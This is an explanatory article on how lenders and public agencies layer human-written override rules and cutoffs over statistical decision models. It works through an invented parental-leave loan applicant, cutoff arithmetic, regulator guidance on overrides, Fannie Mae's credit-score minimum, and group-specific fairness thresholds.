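# Human-written rules that override model decisions in lending and other automated systems

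## What does it mean for a written rule to override a model's decision?

Banks, benefit agencies and tax offices use computers to make many of their decisions about people. In lending, a statistical model uses what the lender knows about an applicant to estimate something, usually the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Lenders often also apply override rules, which are conditions that people wrote in advance, each with an outcome attached. A case that meets one of these conditions gets that outcome, whatever the model's estimate would have led to. The rule layer is the set of override rules that a system applies after the model has produced its output.

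The arrangement is familiar in banking. In its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, describes automated lending systems that add "rules or overlays" to a credit score. That passage dates from 2007. The arrangement is also common outside banking. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most of the projects it covered process a model's output further before using it. Some apply rules written by experts, for instance to stop a medical system from prescribing two incompatible drugs together. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) call the general design "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". They caution that the rules limit what can happen but don't ensure that a proposal that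 passes them is the best one.

### One application from start to finish

In an invented case that later sections also use, someone applies for a loan after parental leave lowered their income. They enclose a letter from their employer documenting the leave.

1. The bank gathers its data: income, existing debts, repayment history, the employer's letter.
2. The model turns the data into a probability of default, the estimated chance that this borrower will fail to repay. The result is 26%. The model has an input for income and none for the reason behind it.
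3. The bank compares the estimate with its cutoff, the point at which approval changes to refusal. The cutoff is 23% (how a lender arrives at such a figure is a matter for the next section).
4. Since 26% is above 23%, the provisional decision is refusal.
5. The system runs the rule layer. One rule covers cases in which the provisional decision is refusal and documented parental leave explains the lower income. This case meets both conditions, so the rule fires.
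6. The rule's action replaces the refusal. The application goes to a person, which makes the final output a referral.

Many lenders use scores instead of probabilities. This reverses the direction, so a high score is good and an applicant fails by falling below the cutoff. In the manual's chapter on scoring, the FDIC (2024) also notes that an error in a credit report makes the score wrong. A rule that uses the same faulty record relies on the same wrong information.

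German banks work in roughly this way, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society. Outside agencies supply credit scores, and the bank feeds them into its own traffic-light model. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst. In the institute's interviews, a bank adviser recalled a real case like that of the invented applicant, in which a mortgage for parents on leave had seemed impossible until a caseworker said to process the application manually. The parents were lucky that the adviser raised their case, whereas a written rule would have sent every such application to manual processing.

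### The definition

Write x for everything on file about a case, p(x) for the model's probability of default and c for the cutoff. The provisional decision m(x) is "refuse" if p(x) is above c and "approve" otherwise. The rule layer is a list of rules R₁, R₂, … Rₙ in order of priority. Each rule Rᵢ has a condition eᵢ, which is either true or false of the case, and an action aᵢ. The final decision d(x) is then:

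- d(x) = aₖ, where Rₖ is the highest-priority rule whose condition is true;
- d(x) = m(x), if no rule's condition is true.

A rule's condition may refer to the provisional decision as well as to the data, as the parental-leave rule does. A rule can also fire without changing the decision. If a bank refuses every applicant with a recent bankruptcy, that rule fires on many people whom the cutoff would have turned away anyway. The rule changes an applicant's outcome only where d(x) differs from m(x).

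The order of priority matters when rules conflict. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, that two rules conflict if at least one case satisfies both and they assign it different outcomes. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) describes a system that settles such conflicts by a fixed ranking, with regulatory rejections first, risk blocks second and business approvals last. If the parental-leave applicant also matched an entry on a sanctions list, a ranking like that would refuse them, and the referral rule would have no effect. Handschuh and colleagues instead propose a design that reports each conflict to a person. That is more careful, but it requires someone with the authority to decide, and many automated systems have no such person at that point.

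### What a rule can do to a decision

A written rule can reject an applicant, approve one, refer the case to a person, or leave an approval in place but change its terms, for instance by lowering the credit limit. A knockout rule rejects applicants automatically, whatever the model's score. When it rejects someone whose score passes the cutoff, lenders call this a high-side override. Approving someone whose score fails is a low-side override. As an example of changed terms, the FDIC says that a bank that has already made a credit offer may be able to grant a smaller credit line to a customer whose score has since dropped, provided that the bank set how the credit line would depend on the score before making the offer.

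These actions differ in how much harm a bad rule can do. *AllotNet* (2026), a system that ranks households for humanitarian aid, builds this difference into its governing principle. The software may queue cases for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". Referral is the mildest of the four actions because it leaves the decision open, but that also means a human reviewer may still refuse the applicant on parental leave.

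### Exceptions without a rule, and retraining

Lenders use the word "override" more broadly than this. The FDIC applies it to any approval or refusal that goes against the system's recommendation, and lists three common kinds. A policy override follows special rules that management has set for certain types of application. An intuitional override relies on someone's judgement instead of the scoring model. An informational override happens when the lender learns something the scoring left out.

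Only the policy override is always an override rule in the sense used here. An intuitional override is a person's decision to depart from the model's output in one case, without a rule that requires it. An informational override can be either. The employer's letter, for example, contains information that the model lacked, and a bank can respond to it with a standing rule or leave the decision to the person reviewing the file. The FDIC tells examiners to expect restraint with overrides of every kind, since a high volume of them amounts to having no cutoff.

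Retraining, by contrast, changes the model itself. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a bank approves loan applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and hold a master's degree, then lowers the age to 26. A model trained on the old decisions may keep refusing 28-year-olds. To retrain it, the bank has to relabel its old cases or wait for new ones. A written rule takes effect immediately, as either a hard or a soft constraint. A hard constraint applies the rule's outcome regardless of the model's output. A soft constraint changes the input and runs the model again, so a 28-year-old is entered as just over 30 and the rest of the file still counts. For the applicant on parental leave, a soft constraint would enter their income from before the leave and accept the model's new estimate.

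Daly and colleagues tested both versions on four standard datasets, none of them about lending, with a simulated user supplying the corrections. Soft constraints improved accuracy between retrainings and mostly did better than hard ones. But when the underlying model had learned from only 2% of the data and never got more, the soft version soon fell behind a model that the researchers kept retraining, while the hard version overtook it. A soft rule relies on the model, so its results are limited by what the model has learned. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, describes this kind of patching as a "band-aid" whose results deteriorate once the intended behaviour moves too far from the model's. Daly and colleagues suggest moving a rule into the training process once training has caught up with the new policy. Until a lender does that,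 the model is unchanged and will give 26% again to the next applicant with the same file and the same leave.

### Where nobody in the case can depart from the output

Override rules matter most in systems where neither the person the decision is about nor the clerk handling the case can depart from the system's output.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) sorts public agencies by whether humans intervene in individual cases fully, partly or not at all. The Dutch student-grant office went through all three stages. Its officials once had enormous leeway and did not always use it well. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff mostly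 typed in forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the application only if the student lodged an objection. Speeding fines in the Netherlands followed a similar course. A public prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. After a reform in 1990, the law no longer allowed such reductions, and the collection agency was not equipped to make them.

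*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that by 2014 computers decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. In some agencies, staff can still influence a result through the information they enter. In the German banks that HIIG studied, front-desk employees can see the applicant's score but have no authority to decide when the signal is clear.

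The person being assessed has even less room to influence the decision. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, notes that people can give an automated system only the evidence it has a field for. One system for allocating home care had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee.

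In such a setting, whoever writes the rules has to exercise moral judgement beforehand. They must think of parental leave before anyone on parental leave applies. Bovens and Zouridis regard system designers and legal policy staff as the successors of the old officials, because they decide how to define vague terms and how to turn a statute into a decision tree. They can get it wrong. An administrative court, for example, rejected the way the student-grant system had coded travel expenses. If no one at the bank has written the parental-leave rule, a clerk who understands the applicant's situation perfectly still can't act on it. Even with the rule in place, the referral helps only when it reaches someone who may decide, such as a risk analyst.

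### Three senses of "unethical output"

People who want rules to prevent unethical outputs can mean quite different things by the phrase.

A model's decisions can go wrong in three ways. They can rest on a forbidden ground, such as race, which the FDIC expects lenders to keep out of their scoring models. They can produce unequal results, with refusals or errors falling more heavily on one group than on another, even when the model uses no forbidden characteristic. They can also be unreasonable for one person, when the system has worked as designed and treated like cases alike but the outcome makes no sense on the facts. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* illustrates how consistent decisions can lack good reasons with a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes, a choice that is arbitrary even if the coach applies the criterion without fail.

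The parental-leave refusal belongs to the last kind, since the cutoff treats a temporary, documented dip in income as the applicant's normal state. The result may also be unequal, because if most applicants on leave are women, the cutoff will refuse women more often for this reason. A rule about parental leave can repair one fault but raise another, since it brings a family circumstance openly into the decision, and someone has to judge whether that is a proper ground for treating applicants differently.

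Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. If that is right, an override rule can't do this either, because it also generalises, in this example by putting everyone on documented leave in one class. But a rule can identify a class of cases in which the model's generalisation is likely to fail and refer them to a person. That is a reason for the rule in the example to refer the applicant rather than simply approve them.

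### Why past data cannot settle what is right

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that training a model on better data cannot, even in principle, replace written rules. Data record what people did, and no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to an ethical judgement about what they ought to do. The fact that people behave in racist ways, for example, does not imply that they ought to. The paper illustrates this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Some users posted racist messages, Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down.

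Kim and colleagues grant that adding a premise, for example that machines ought to share our values whatever those are, closes the logical gap. But the premise itself needs a justification, which facts about behaviour cannot provide. Learning only from unbiased people is not enough either, since much bias is unconscious and hard to screen out. They conclude that the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions must consist of if–then rules, tested against principles that have their own justification. Data are still needed to check the facts on which a principle depends. Suppose the rule is that an ambulance uses its siren whenever this gets it there sooner. Testing the rule against the principle means asking whether the siren would still work if every ambulance used it on every trip. We can find out by observing drivers, and the answer is probably no.

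In lending, a default model predicts repayment rather than imitating anyone's ethics, and 26% may be a good prediction. People decide what the lender ought to do with that prediction when they choose to refuse applicants above 23%. Repayment records can show how often people with reduced incomes default, but not whether it is fair to refuse someone whose income dropped because of parental leave.

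So somebody has to supply a normative premise, and it may be a bad one. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which professional ethicists were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else. They use this to argue against training machines on ethicists' opinions, but it applies equally to people who write override rules. They propose deriving principles from the logic of giving reasons for an action and relying less on intuitions about cases. But they do not try to defend the particular principles they chose, and a bank's policy department is unlikely to work that way. The is–ought argument shows that a lender cannot avoid making a moral choice somewhere in the system, but it does not show that the person who wrote the parental-leave rule, or left it out, chose well.

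## How do threshold rules decide loan applications?

The bank in the parental-leave example refused anyone whose probability of default was above 23%. Suppose it earns $300 on a repaid loan, loses $1,000 on a default, and neither earns nor loses anything on a refusal. It would then lose money on average by lending to anyone whose probability of default was above about 23%.

### Where the 23% comes from

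Let p be the probability of default. If the bank approves the loan, it earns $300 with probability 1 − p and loses $1,000 with probability p. Its expected profit is:

300(1 − p) − 1000p = 300 − 1300p

If a lender earns 300 on a repaid loan and loses 1,000 on a default, approving a loan is profitable on average when the probability of default, p, is below 300/1300, or about 23%. More generally, if the lender earns g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default, the cutoff that maximises profit is g/(g + l).

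If the model's estimate of 26% is right, approving the applicant on leave would lose the bank $38 on average ($300 − $338). If the drop in income is temporary and the true probability is 15%, approval would earn $105 on average, and the refusal is a mistake even by the bank's own standard. The calculation leaves out any harm a refusal does to the applicant.

The cutoff moves when the amounts change:

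| Profit on a repaid loan | Loss on a default | Cutoff | Decision at 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,000 | 23.1% | Refuse |
| $400 | $1,000 | 28.6% | Approve |
| $300 | $1,100 | 21.4% | Refuse |
| $300 | $2,000 | 13.0% | Refuse |
| $600 | $2,000 | 23.1% | Refuse |

Only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so doubling both makes no difference. If the bank made $100 more profit per loan, it would approve the applicant on leave, even though nothing about the applicant had changed.

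A bank can easily get these amounts wrong. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of its credit card manual, notes that credit scoring is good at predicting whether borrowers will default but generally not at predicting how much the lender will lose. A bank that assumes a loss of $1,000 but loses $2,000 should have set its cutoff at 13%.

### Finding the cutoff from past loans

The formula needs accurate probabilities, but most scores only rank applicants from riskier to safer. To turn a score into a probability, lenders calibrate it, which means checking how often past borrowers with that score failed to repay. In an example from the FDIC, a credit bureau's chart predicts that one in 20 loans to borrowers with a certain score will go bad, but the bank finds that five in 20 do. With the amounts above, the bank would expect to earn an average of $235 per loan but would lose $25.

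A lender can also skip the formula and look for the cutoff that would have made the most money in the past:

1. Take loans that have already ended in repayment or default, and sort them by the model's estimate.
2. Place a possible cutoff halfway between each pair of neighbouring estimates.
3. For each possible cutoff, look at the loans the bank would have approved. Add $300 for every repayment and subtract $1,000 for every default.
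4. Keep the cutoff with the highest total.

Here is the method applied to ten invented loans:

| Estimated probability of default | Outcome | Total profit from this loan and all safer ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Repaid | $300 |
| 8% | Repaid | $600 |
| 11% | Repaid | $900 |
| 14% | Default | −$100 |
| 17% | Repaid | $200 |
| 20% | Repaid | $500 |
| 24% | Repaid | $800 |
| 28% | Repaid | $1,100 |
| 33% | Default | $100 |
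| 40% | Default | −$900 |

The total peaks at $1,100, so the best cutoff is 30.5%, halfway between 28% and 33%. This is well above 23% only by chance. If the borrower at 28% had defaulted, the total would have peaked at $900 and the cutoff would have dropped to 12.5%. With thousands of loans and accurate probabilities, the method should give a cutoff close to the formula's answer. For building a scoring model, the FDIC mentions samples of at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants.

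Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A bank that has always refused everyone above 23% has no repayment records for that group, so its own data can't show that the cutoff is too strict. Lenders instead make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have performed, a procedure called reject inferencing. According to the FDIC, lending to these people just to improve the model would be too expensive and potentially harmful.

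### How banks set and move their cutoffs

According to the FDIC, bank managers set the cutoff by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the cost of the extra bad accounts, and they often consider marketing and customer service expenses too. A bank that wants to grow can lower its minimum score and accept higher losses. Some banks use different cutoffs for different populations, which raises fairness questions discussed in the next section.

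Many banks aim for a particular loss rate. A cutoff limits how risky each borrower can be, but the loss rate also depends on how many borrowers come from each part of the accepted score range. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a since-rescinded bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, describes how banks misjudged this mix. A bank would send credit offers to people in a range of scores with an acceptable average loss. Those at the weak end accepted much more often than the bank had expected, and those at the strong end much less often. Losses could then far exceed the projection, even though borrowers at each score level performed very much as the model had predicted.

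Cutoffs also go out of date. In an example from the OCC, a score of 200 at first means 60 good accounts for every bad one, but only 30 after conditions worsen. The model still ranks applicants in the right order, so its developers may call it valid, but a bank that keeps its cutoff at 200 now takes about twice the risk on its weakest approvals. The bank may not notice for some time, since it can take up to two years to learn which new borrowers are creditworthy. Moving the cutoff is then the easiest remedy, because a new model may take another 12 to 24 months to develop and validate.

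### Cutoff bands and two-score matrices

A bank gains little by having someone review an applicant whose probability of default is 2%. It expects to earn $274 on the loan, and the reviewer would have to find something alarming to change the decision. At 24%, the bank expects to lose $12, and slightly favorable information could make the loan profitable. Some banks therefore use a cutoff band, a range of scores for which an analyst reviews the application. The OCC mentions banks with a band from 190 to 210.

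If the bank in the example had a review band from 20% to 30%, the applicant on leave would reach an analyst without any rule about parental leave. Another applicant on leave, with an estimate of 35%, would not, because the band selects people only by how close their estimates are to the cutoff. The parental-leave rule selects people because there is a specific reason to doubt their estimates.

Other lenders use two scores, each with its own cutoff. The FDIC calls this a dual-scoring matrix. A common version uses a credit bureau score, based on the applicant's record with other lenders, and an application score, based on answers on the form such as income and time in the job.

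| | Passes the bureau cutoff | Fails the bureau cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the application cutoff** | Approve | Gray area |
| **Fails the application cutoff** | Gray area | Refuse |

The applicant on leave could easily pass on repayment history and fail on income. To decide on applicants with mixed results, the bank has to track how much it has lost on each combination of scores. It can then approve applicants whose combinations have led to low losses and refuse the rest, including some who would have qualified on a single score.

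The second score can measure something other than risk. The OCC describes a bank that combines a credit score with a prediction of who will carry a large unpaid balance from month to month. Such a bank would probably turn away some reliable applicants who would pay in full every month, and approve some with low credit scores who would carry a balance. This can be profitable because unpaid balances earn interest, but it means that a refusal doesn't always show that the bank judged the applicant a bad risk.

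### Fixed policy limits

A fixed policy limit is a condition that applicants must meet regardless of the model's estimate, such as a minimum credit score or a maximum ratio of debt payments to income. If the system automatically refuses everyone who doesn't meet it, the limit is a knockout rule. Suppose the applicant on leave pays $1,200 a month towards debts. That is 30% of their normal monthly income of $4,000, but 46% of the $2,600 they receive during leave. A bank with a maximum ratio of 40% would refuse them even if the model estimated their probability of default at 5%.

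A cutoff separates applicants with nearly the same risk of default. Suppose one applicant has a 22.9% probability of default and another has 23.2%, a difference of three defaults per 1,000 borrowers. If the cutoff falls between them, the bank lends only to the first. The decision matters much more to the applicants than to the bank, which would expect to earn $2.30 on the first loan and lose $1.60 on the second.

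A fixed limit may also reduce the bank's profit. The bank refuses an applicant with a debt ratio of 40.1% and a 5% probability of default, even though the loan would have earned it $235 on average.

Threshold rules are useful because the model may be wrong or may leave out something important. The FDIC wants lending standards to be clear and measurable, so that managers can check whether staff follow them. For credit cards secured on a home, it says lenders should usually consider income and debts as well as the credit score. But it cautions against relying too heavily on limits on the size of a loan relative to the home's value, because a loan is not automatically sound if it is within those limits or high-risk if it is above them.

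The manual's discussion of preapproved credit card offers shows how sharp a limit can be. Suppose a bank requires a score of 700 and checks the score again after the customer has accepted. The bank most likely doesn't have to issue the card if the score has dropped to 695, but it does if the score has dropped 76 points, from 780 to 704. The nine points between 695 and 704 may mean very little. The FDIC elsewhere uses an illustrative scale on which every 31 points double the odds of a bad account. On that scale, a score nine points lower raises the odds by about 22%, which could mean a 6% chance instead of a 5% chance.

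Record-keeping can also affect whether an applicant meets a cutoff. The three main US credit bureaus may give the same person slightly different scores, for instance because they collected the data on different dates. Banks often choose a bureau based on the applicant's location. The FDIC notes that if a lender hasn't reported a customer's credit limit, the scoring model may use the customer's highest past balance instead. This can make the customer seem to be using more of the available credit, which lowers the score.

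### Fannie Mae's 620 minimum

Until late 2025, Fannie Mae's automated system, Desktop Underwriter, generally required borrowers to have a credit score of at least 620. Fannie Mae is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, and the system assesses whether a loan is eligible for sale to it. Lenders use Desktop Underwriter for most of their loans, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). For joint applications, the system originally compared the minimum with the lowest of the borrowers' median scores, but Fannie Mae's *Another Step to Unlock Homeownership for Underserved Borrowers* announced a switch to the average. A couple with median scores of 600 and 660 would have failed before the switch and passed after it.

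Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed the minimum credit score requirement for applications created on or after November 16, 2025. According to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025), a "minimum credit risk standard" replaced it, which relies on Desktop Underwriter's own evaluation of the borrower's credit. The same update dropped a minimum score of 720 for people buying a second home or investment property who would then have seven to ten financed properties.

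There is still a threshold, but it applies to a different measurement. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains that the old minimum determined whether a borrower was eligible for a risk assessment. The assessment itself uses Fannie Mae's own models instead of credit scores from outside companies. One of these models is what Fannie Mae's *Historical Credit Score Files* calls the Fannie Score, which typically runs from 400 to 950. It predicts missed mortgage payments, while outside credit scores predict missed payments on any type of account.

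How much difference the change makes is unclear. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae, stressed that underwriting standards had not been relaxed, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*. A mortgage lender quoted in the article expected a big impact on people with little or no credit history. They could both be right, because dropping the 620 minimum changes the result only for people who would have failed it but who pass Fannie Mae's own assessment. If there are few of them, overall standards have hardly changed, though the change may decide whether those people can get this kind of mortgage. Applicants could previously compare their own score with 620 before applying, but the release notes give no figure for the new minimum.

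In a letter to lenders dated September 9, 2026, *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability*, Fannie Mae still required minimum credit scores for loans that a person assesses without Desktop Underwriter, though it has since revised its requirements for those loans. Companies that deal with Fannie Mae can also set stricter rules. Pennymac, which buys loans from other lenders, adopted Fannie Mae's change to minimum credit scores with its own exceptions, described in Pennymac's *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates*.

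### When lenders depart from the cutoff

A bank makes a high-side override when it refuses an applicant who passes the cutoff, generally because it has learned something damaging about them. It makes a low-side override when it approves an applicant who fails the cutoff. It may do so because of favourable information that the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank, an example the OCC gives.

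Regulators measure low-side and high-side overrides separately. The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the minimum score whom the bank approves anyway, and the high-side rate is the share of applicants above it whom the bank refuses. Suppose 700 applicants score above the minimum and 300 score below it. If the bank refuses 35 of the 700 and approves 30 of the 300, its high-side rate is 5% and its low-side rate is 10%.

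Banks with a cutoff band from 190 to 210 commonly left everyone who scored inside it out of their override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended using 210 as the cutoff when counting overrides, which makes an approval at 200 a low-side override. If a bank leaves these cases out, it can't tell how well its scores work for marginal applicants.

The FDIC warns that making many overrides amounts to having no cutoff. This is literally true if a bank approves as large a share of the applicants who fail the cutoff as of those who pass, because the cutoff then doesn't affect anyone's chances. Overrides can also lose money. If applicants who fail have an average default probability of 35%, approving them at random would lose the bank $155 per loan. To make money on overrides, the bank would have to pick out a group that defaults less than 23% of the time.

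Overrides also make the model harder to judge. If staff approve only the most promising applicants who score below the threshold, those borrowers may repay well, and the model will seem too strict for everyone with the same score. The FDIC says exceptions to lending policy should be rare in an automated system. But it also treats a complete lack of exceptions as a warning sign, because the policy may be too general to set clear limits on risk.

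Both regulators accept that overrides may rise temporarily for good reasons. When a bank replaces human judgement with an automated system, for example, staff may override it more often until they have reasonable confidence in it. The OCC adds that banks should phase out overrides that have not proved effective. In American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, Wayne Rushton, a senior OCC official, said that a bank may also use overrides to expand a particular kind of lending if it applies them fairly and equally.

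A persistently high override rate may mean that the model is missing a relevant factor. The OCC told banks to set a maximum override rate and to monitor overrides for signs of missing factors. If analysts keep overriding the model to approve applicants on parental leave, the bank has a good reason to write a rule for those applicants or to change the model.

Rushton worried mainly that frequent overrides would lead banks to apply different criteria to different people. The OCC reasoned that when a bank decides by score alone, two people with different scores are not in the same position, so giving them different results is not unequal treatment. Once staff can override the score, they may make exceptions for some applicants and not for others. The OCC therefore said that its examiners might compare people a bank had approved through overrides with applicants from legally protected groups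 it had refused at about the same score, to check whether the refused applicants were just as well qualified. The parental-leave rule only partly reduces this risk, since the analyst who receives the referrals may still approve one applicant and refuse another.

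## Can a different threshold correct an unfair lending model?

A bank can change who gets a loan without changing its model, by giving one group of applicants a different cutoff. For example, a lower cutoff for group B works as an override rule that approves applicants from that group who score between B's cutoff and the general one. A rule like this can make the groups' approval rates equal, however the bank chooses to define equality. Whether it makes the lending fairer depends on why the rates differed. A later section covers whether it is lawful.

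A hypothetical bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. It approves applicants whose scores meet a cutoff, so a lower cutoff is more lenient. The bank uses the same cutoff for everyone, the score that corresponds to a 23% chance of default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, and approved | 720 (90%) | 420 (70%) |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
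| Would default, and approved | 40 | 40 |
| All approvals | 760 (76%) | 460 (46%) |

The bank applies one standard to everybody, yet it refuses 10% of the reliable borrowers in A and 30% of those in B.

### What the bank could make equal

The simplest target is equal approval rates, which researchers call demographic parity:

P(approve | A) = P(approve | B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed looking only at people who would repay. They call this equal opportunity:

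P(approve | would repay, A) = P(approve | would repay, B)

A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default.

Hardt and colleagues object to equal approval rates for two reasons. A bank can meet the target by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which may happen by accident if it has little data on the second group. The target also rules out perfect prediction, because a bank that knew exactly who would repay would approve 800 people from A and 600 from B. Those approvals would satisfy equal opportunity but not equal approval rates.

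To reach equal opportunity, the bank could lower B's cutoff until it approves 90% of B's reliable borrowers. This adds 120 loans that people repay and 60 that they don't. At $300 earned per repaid loan and $1,000 lost per default, the bank gains $36,000 and loses $60,000, a net cost of $24,000. To reach equal approval rates it would have to go further, to 760 approvals. Suppose 40 of the next 120 applicants would repay:

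| Policy for B | Repaid | Defaults | Approval rate | Approval rate among those who would repay | Profit on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff as A | 420 | 40 | 46% | 70% | $86,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 540 | 100 | 64% | 90% | $62,000 |
| Equal approval rates | 580 | 180 | 76% | 97% | −$6,000 |

Under equal approval rates, a reliable borrower now has a better chance in B (97%) than in A (90%).

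Both definitions also allow the bank to equalise by treating A worse. It could raise A's cutoff until it approved only 70% of A's reliable borrowers. If this turned away 160 people who would repay and 25 who would default, it would cost the bank $23,000, slightly less than helping B, but nobody in B would be better off. The cheapest way to reach equal opportunity is usually to be a little more lenient with B and a little stricter with A, because applicants very close to the profit-maximising cutoff barely affect profit either way.

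### Setting the cutoffs, and what it cost on real credit scores

The method of Hardt and colleagues finds that cheapest solution:

1. For each group, use past outcomes to work out what share of the reliable borrowers each possible cutoff would approve.
2. Pick a target share and find the cutoff in each group that produces it.
3. Add up the profit from both groups.
4. Repeat with other target shares and keep the most profitable one.

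The bank needs outcomes by group to set the cutoffs, but after that it needs only each applicant's score and group. Equalized odds is harder to reach because a single cutoff per group can rarely match both rates. In that case, the method uses two cutoffs per group and randomly approves some of the applicants who score between them. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) supports the general approach by proving that, for several common measures of disparity, group cutoffs are the most accurate way to stay within a limit on disparity.

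Hardt and colleagues tested different thresholds on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans. They assumed that a lender makes money by lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Policy | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs chosen only for profit | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
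| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

With a single cutoff for everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying than others. Requiring equal approval rates reversed this, as in the invented example. Equalized odds was expensive because the scores predicted default less accurately for minorities, and the criterion in effect makes a lender predict default for everyone as poorly as it does for the group it predicts worst.

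The percentages are only illustrative. "Default" here meant falling 90 days behind on any account. Among people with a score of 620, 18% did so, but their chance of defaulting on a particular new loan was about 2%. The researchers chose the broader measure because it shows the contrast between the criteria better. It also let them avoid guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid. Real lenders have to make that guess, and their 70% figure for group B would depend on it.

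Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity partly by the incentive it creates. If a bank predicts poorly for a small group, the bank bears the loss, and unlike a refused applicant, it can collect better data. They don't treat passing the test as proof of fairness, or failing it as proof of unfairness. They construct two cases with identical statistics, one where the best score uses something like the language a person speaks at home, which only reveals their group, and another where it uses wealth, which directly affects repayment. Most people would judge these cases differently, but no test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish them.

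Lenders also have to keep group cutoffs up to date. *findr* (2026), a study of credit scoring, points out that cutoffs tuned to satisfy a fairness criterion may stop satisfying it when the lender's general cutoff moves, as it does when the lender has less to lend or wants less risk. The study instead builds the fairness requirement into training, by penalising differences between the groups' whole score distributions. The result then depends less on one cutoff, though the method doesn't guarantee a particular level of fairness at every cutoff. It also requires changing the model, which a bank that buys its scores from an outside agency can't do.

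### Reversing decisions close to the cutoff

*Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018) describes a different approach, called reject-option classification. A "reject option" withholds a model's decision when its prediction is uncertain; the term does not refer to rejecting the applicant. A rule then decides those cases by group. AIF360, a fairness software toolkit, implements this by giving favourable outcomes to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group within a band around the decision boundary.

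According to *Post-processing Algorithms*, an online guide, the reasoning is that bias is most likely to have influenced the ambiguous cases. The guide defines the band as all cases where max(p, 1 − p) ≤ θ. With θ at 0.6, the band runs from 40% to 60%. That suits a model that decides at 50%, but a lender with a cutoff of 23% would already refuse everyone in the band. Such a lender has to place the band around its own cutoff. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes this more general version of the method, in which the band can lie between any two scores.

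Suppose the band runs from an 18% to a 28% chance of default. The bank refuses an A applicant at 19%, giving up an expected profit of $53, and approves a B applicant at 27%, with an expected loss of $51. Cutoffs of 18% for A and 28% for B would produce the same decisions, so the objections to group cutoffs apply here too.

How well a band works depends on the kind of bias. If the model overstates the risk of everyone in B by five percentage points, the wrong refusals are all within five points of the cutoff, so a band can cover them. If the model is badly wrong about a few people, their scores may be far outside the band.

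The estimate for the applicant on parental leave, 26%, falls inside the band. If the bank treats women as the disadvantaged group, it approves her but refuses a man on parental leave whose file is otherwise identical, although the model has made the same mistake about him. The parental-leave rule would have referred them both.

The rule also needs to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, as *CAFP* (2026) notes of reject-option methods in general. *CAFP* proposes a method that avoids this by querying the model twice for each applicant and averaging the results.

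### The case for one cutoff

To bring B's rate up to 90%, the bank approves B applicants who have, on average, a 33% chance of default, while still refusing A applicants with a 25% chance. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that it is often better to treat people with similar risks similarly, whatever their group.

They start from the cutoff formula. If each repaid loan earns the same, each default costs the same and the estimates are accurate, the 23% cutoff gives the best decision for every applicant. Any other pair of cutoffs would approve some loans that lose money on average or refuse some that would make money.

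Counting the borrower's benefit as well as the bank's profit doesn't by itself justify two cutoffs. Suppose a repaid loan is worth $500 to the bank and the borrower together, and a default still costs $1,000. The best cutoff rises from 23% to 33% for both A and B. Different cutoffs make sense in this framework only if the benefits or costs differ between the groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that these sometimes differ, and mention that separate lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

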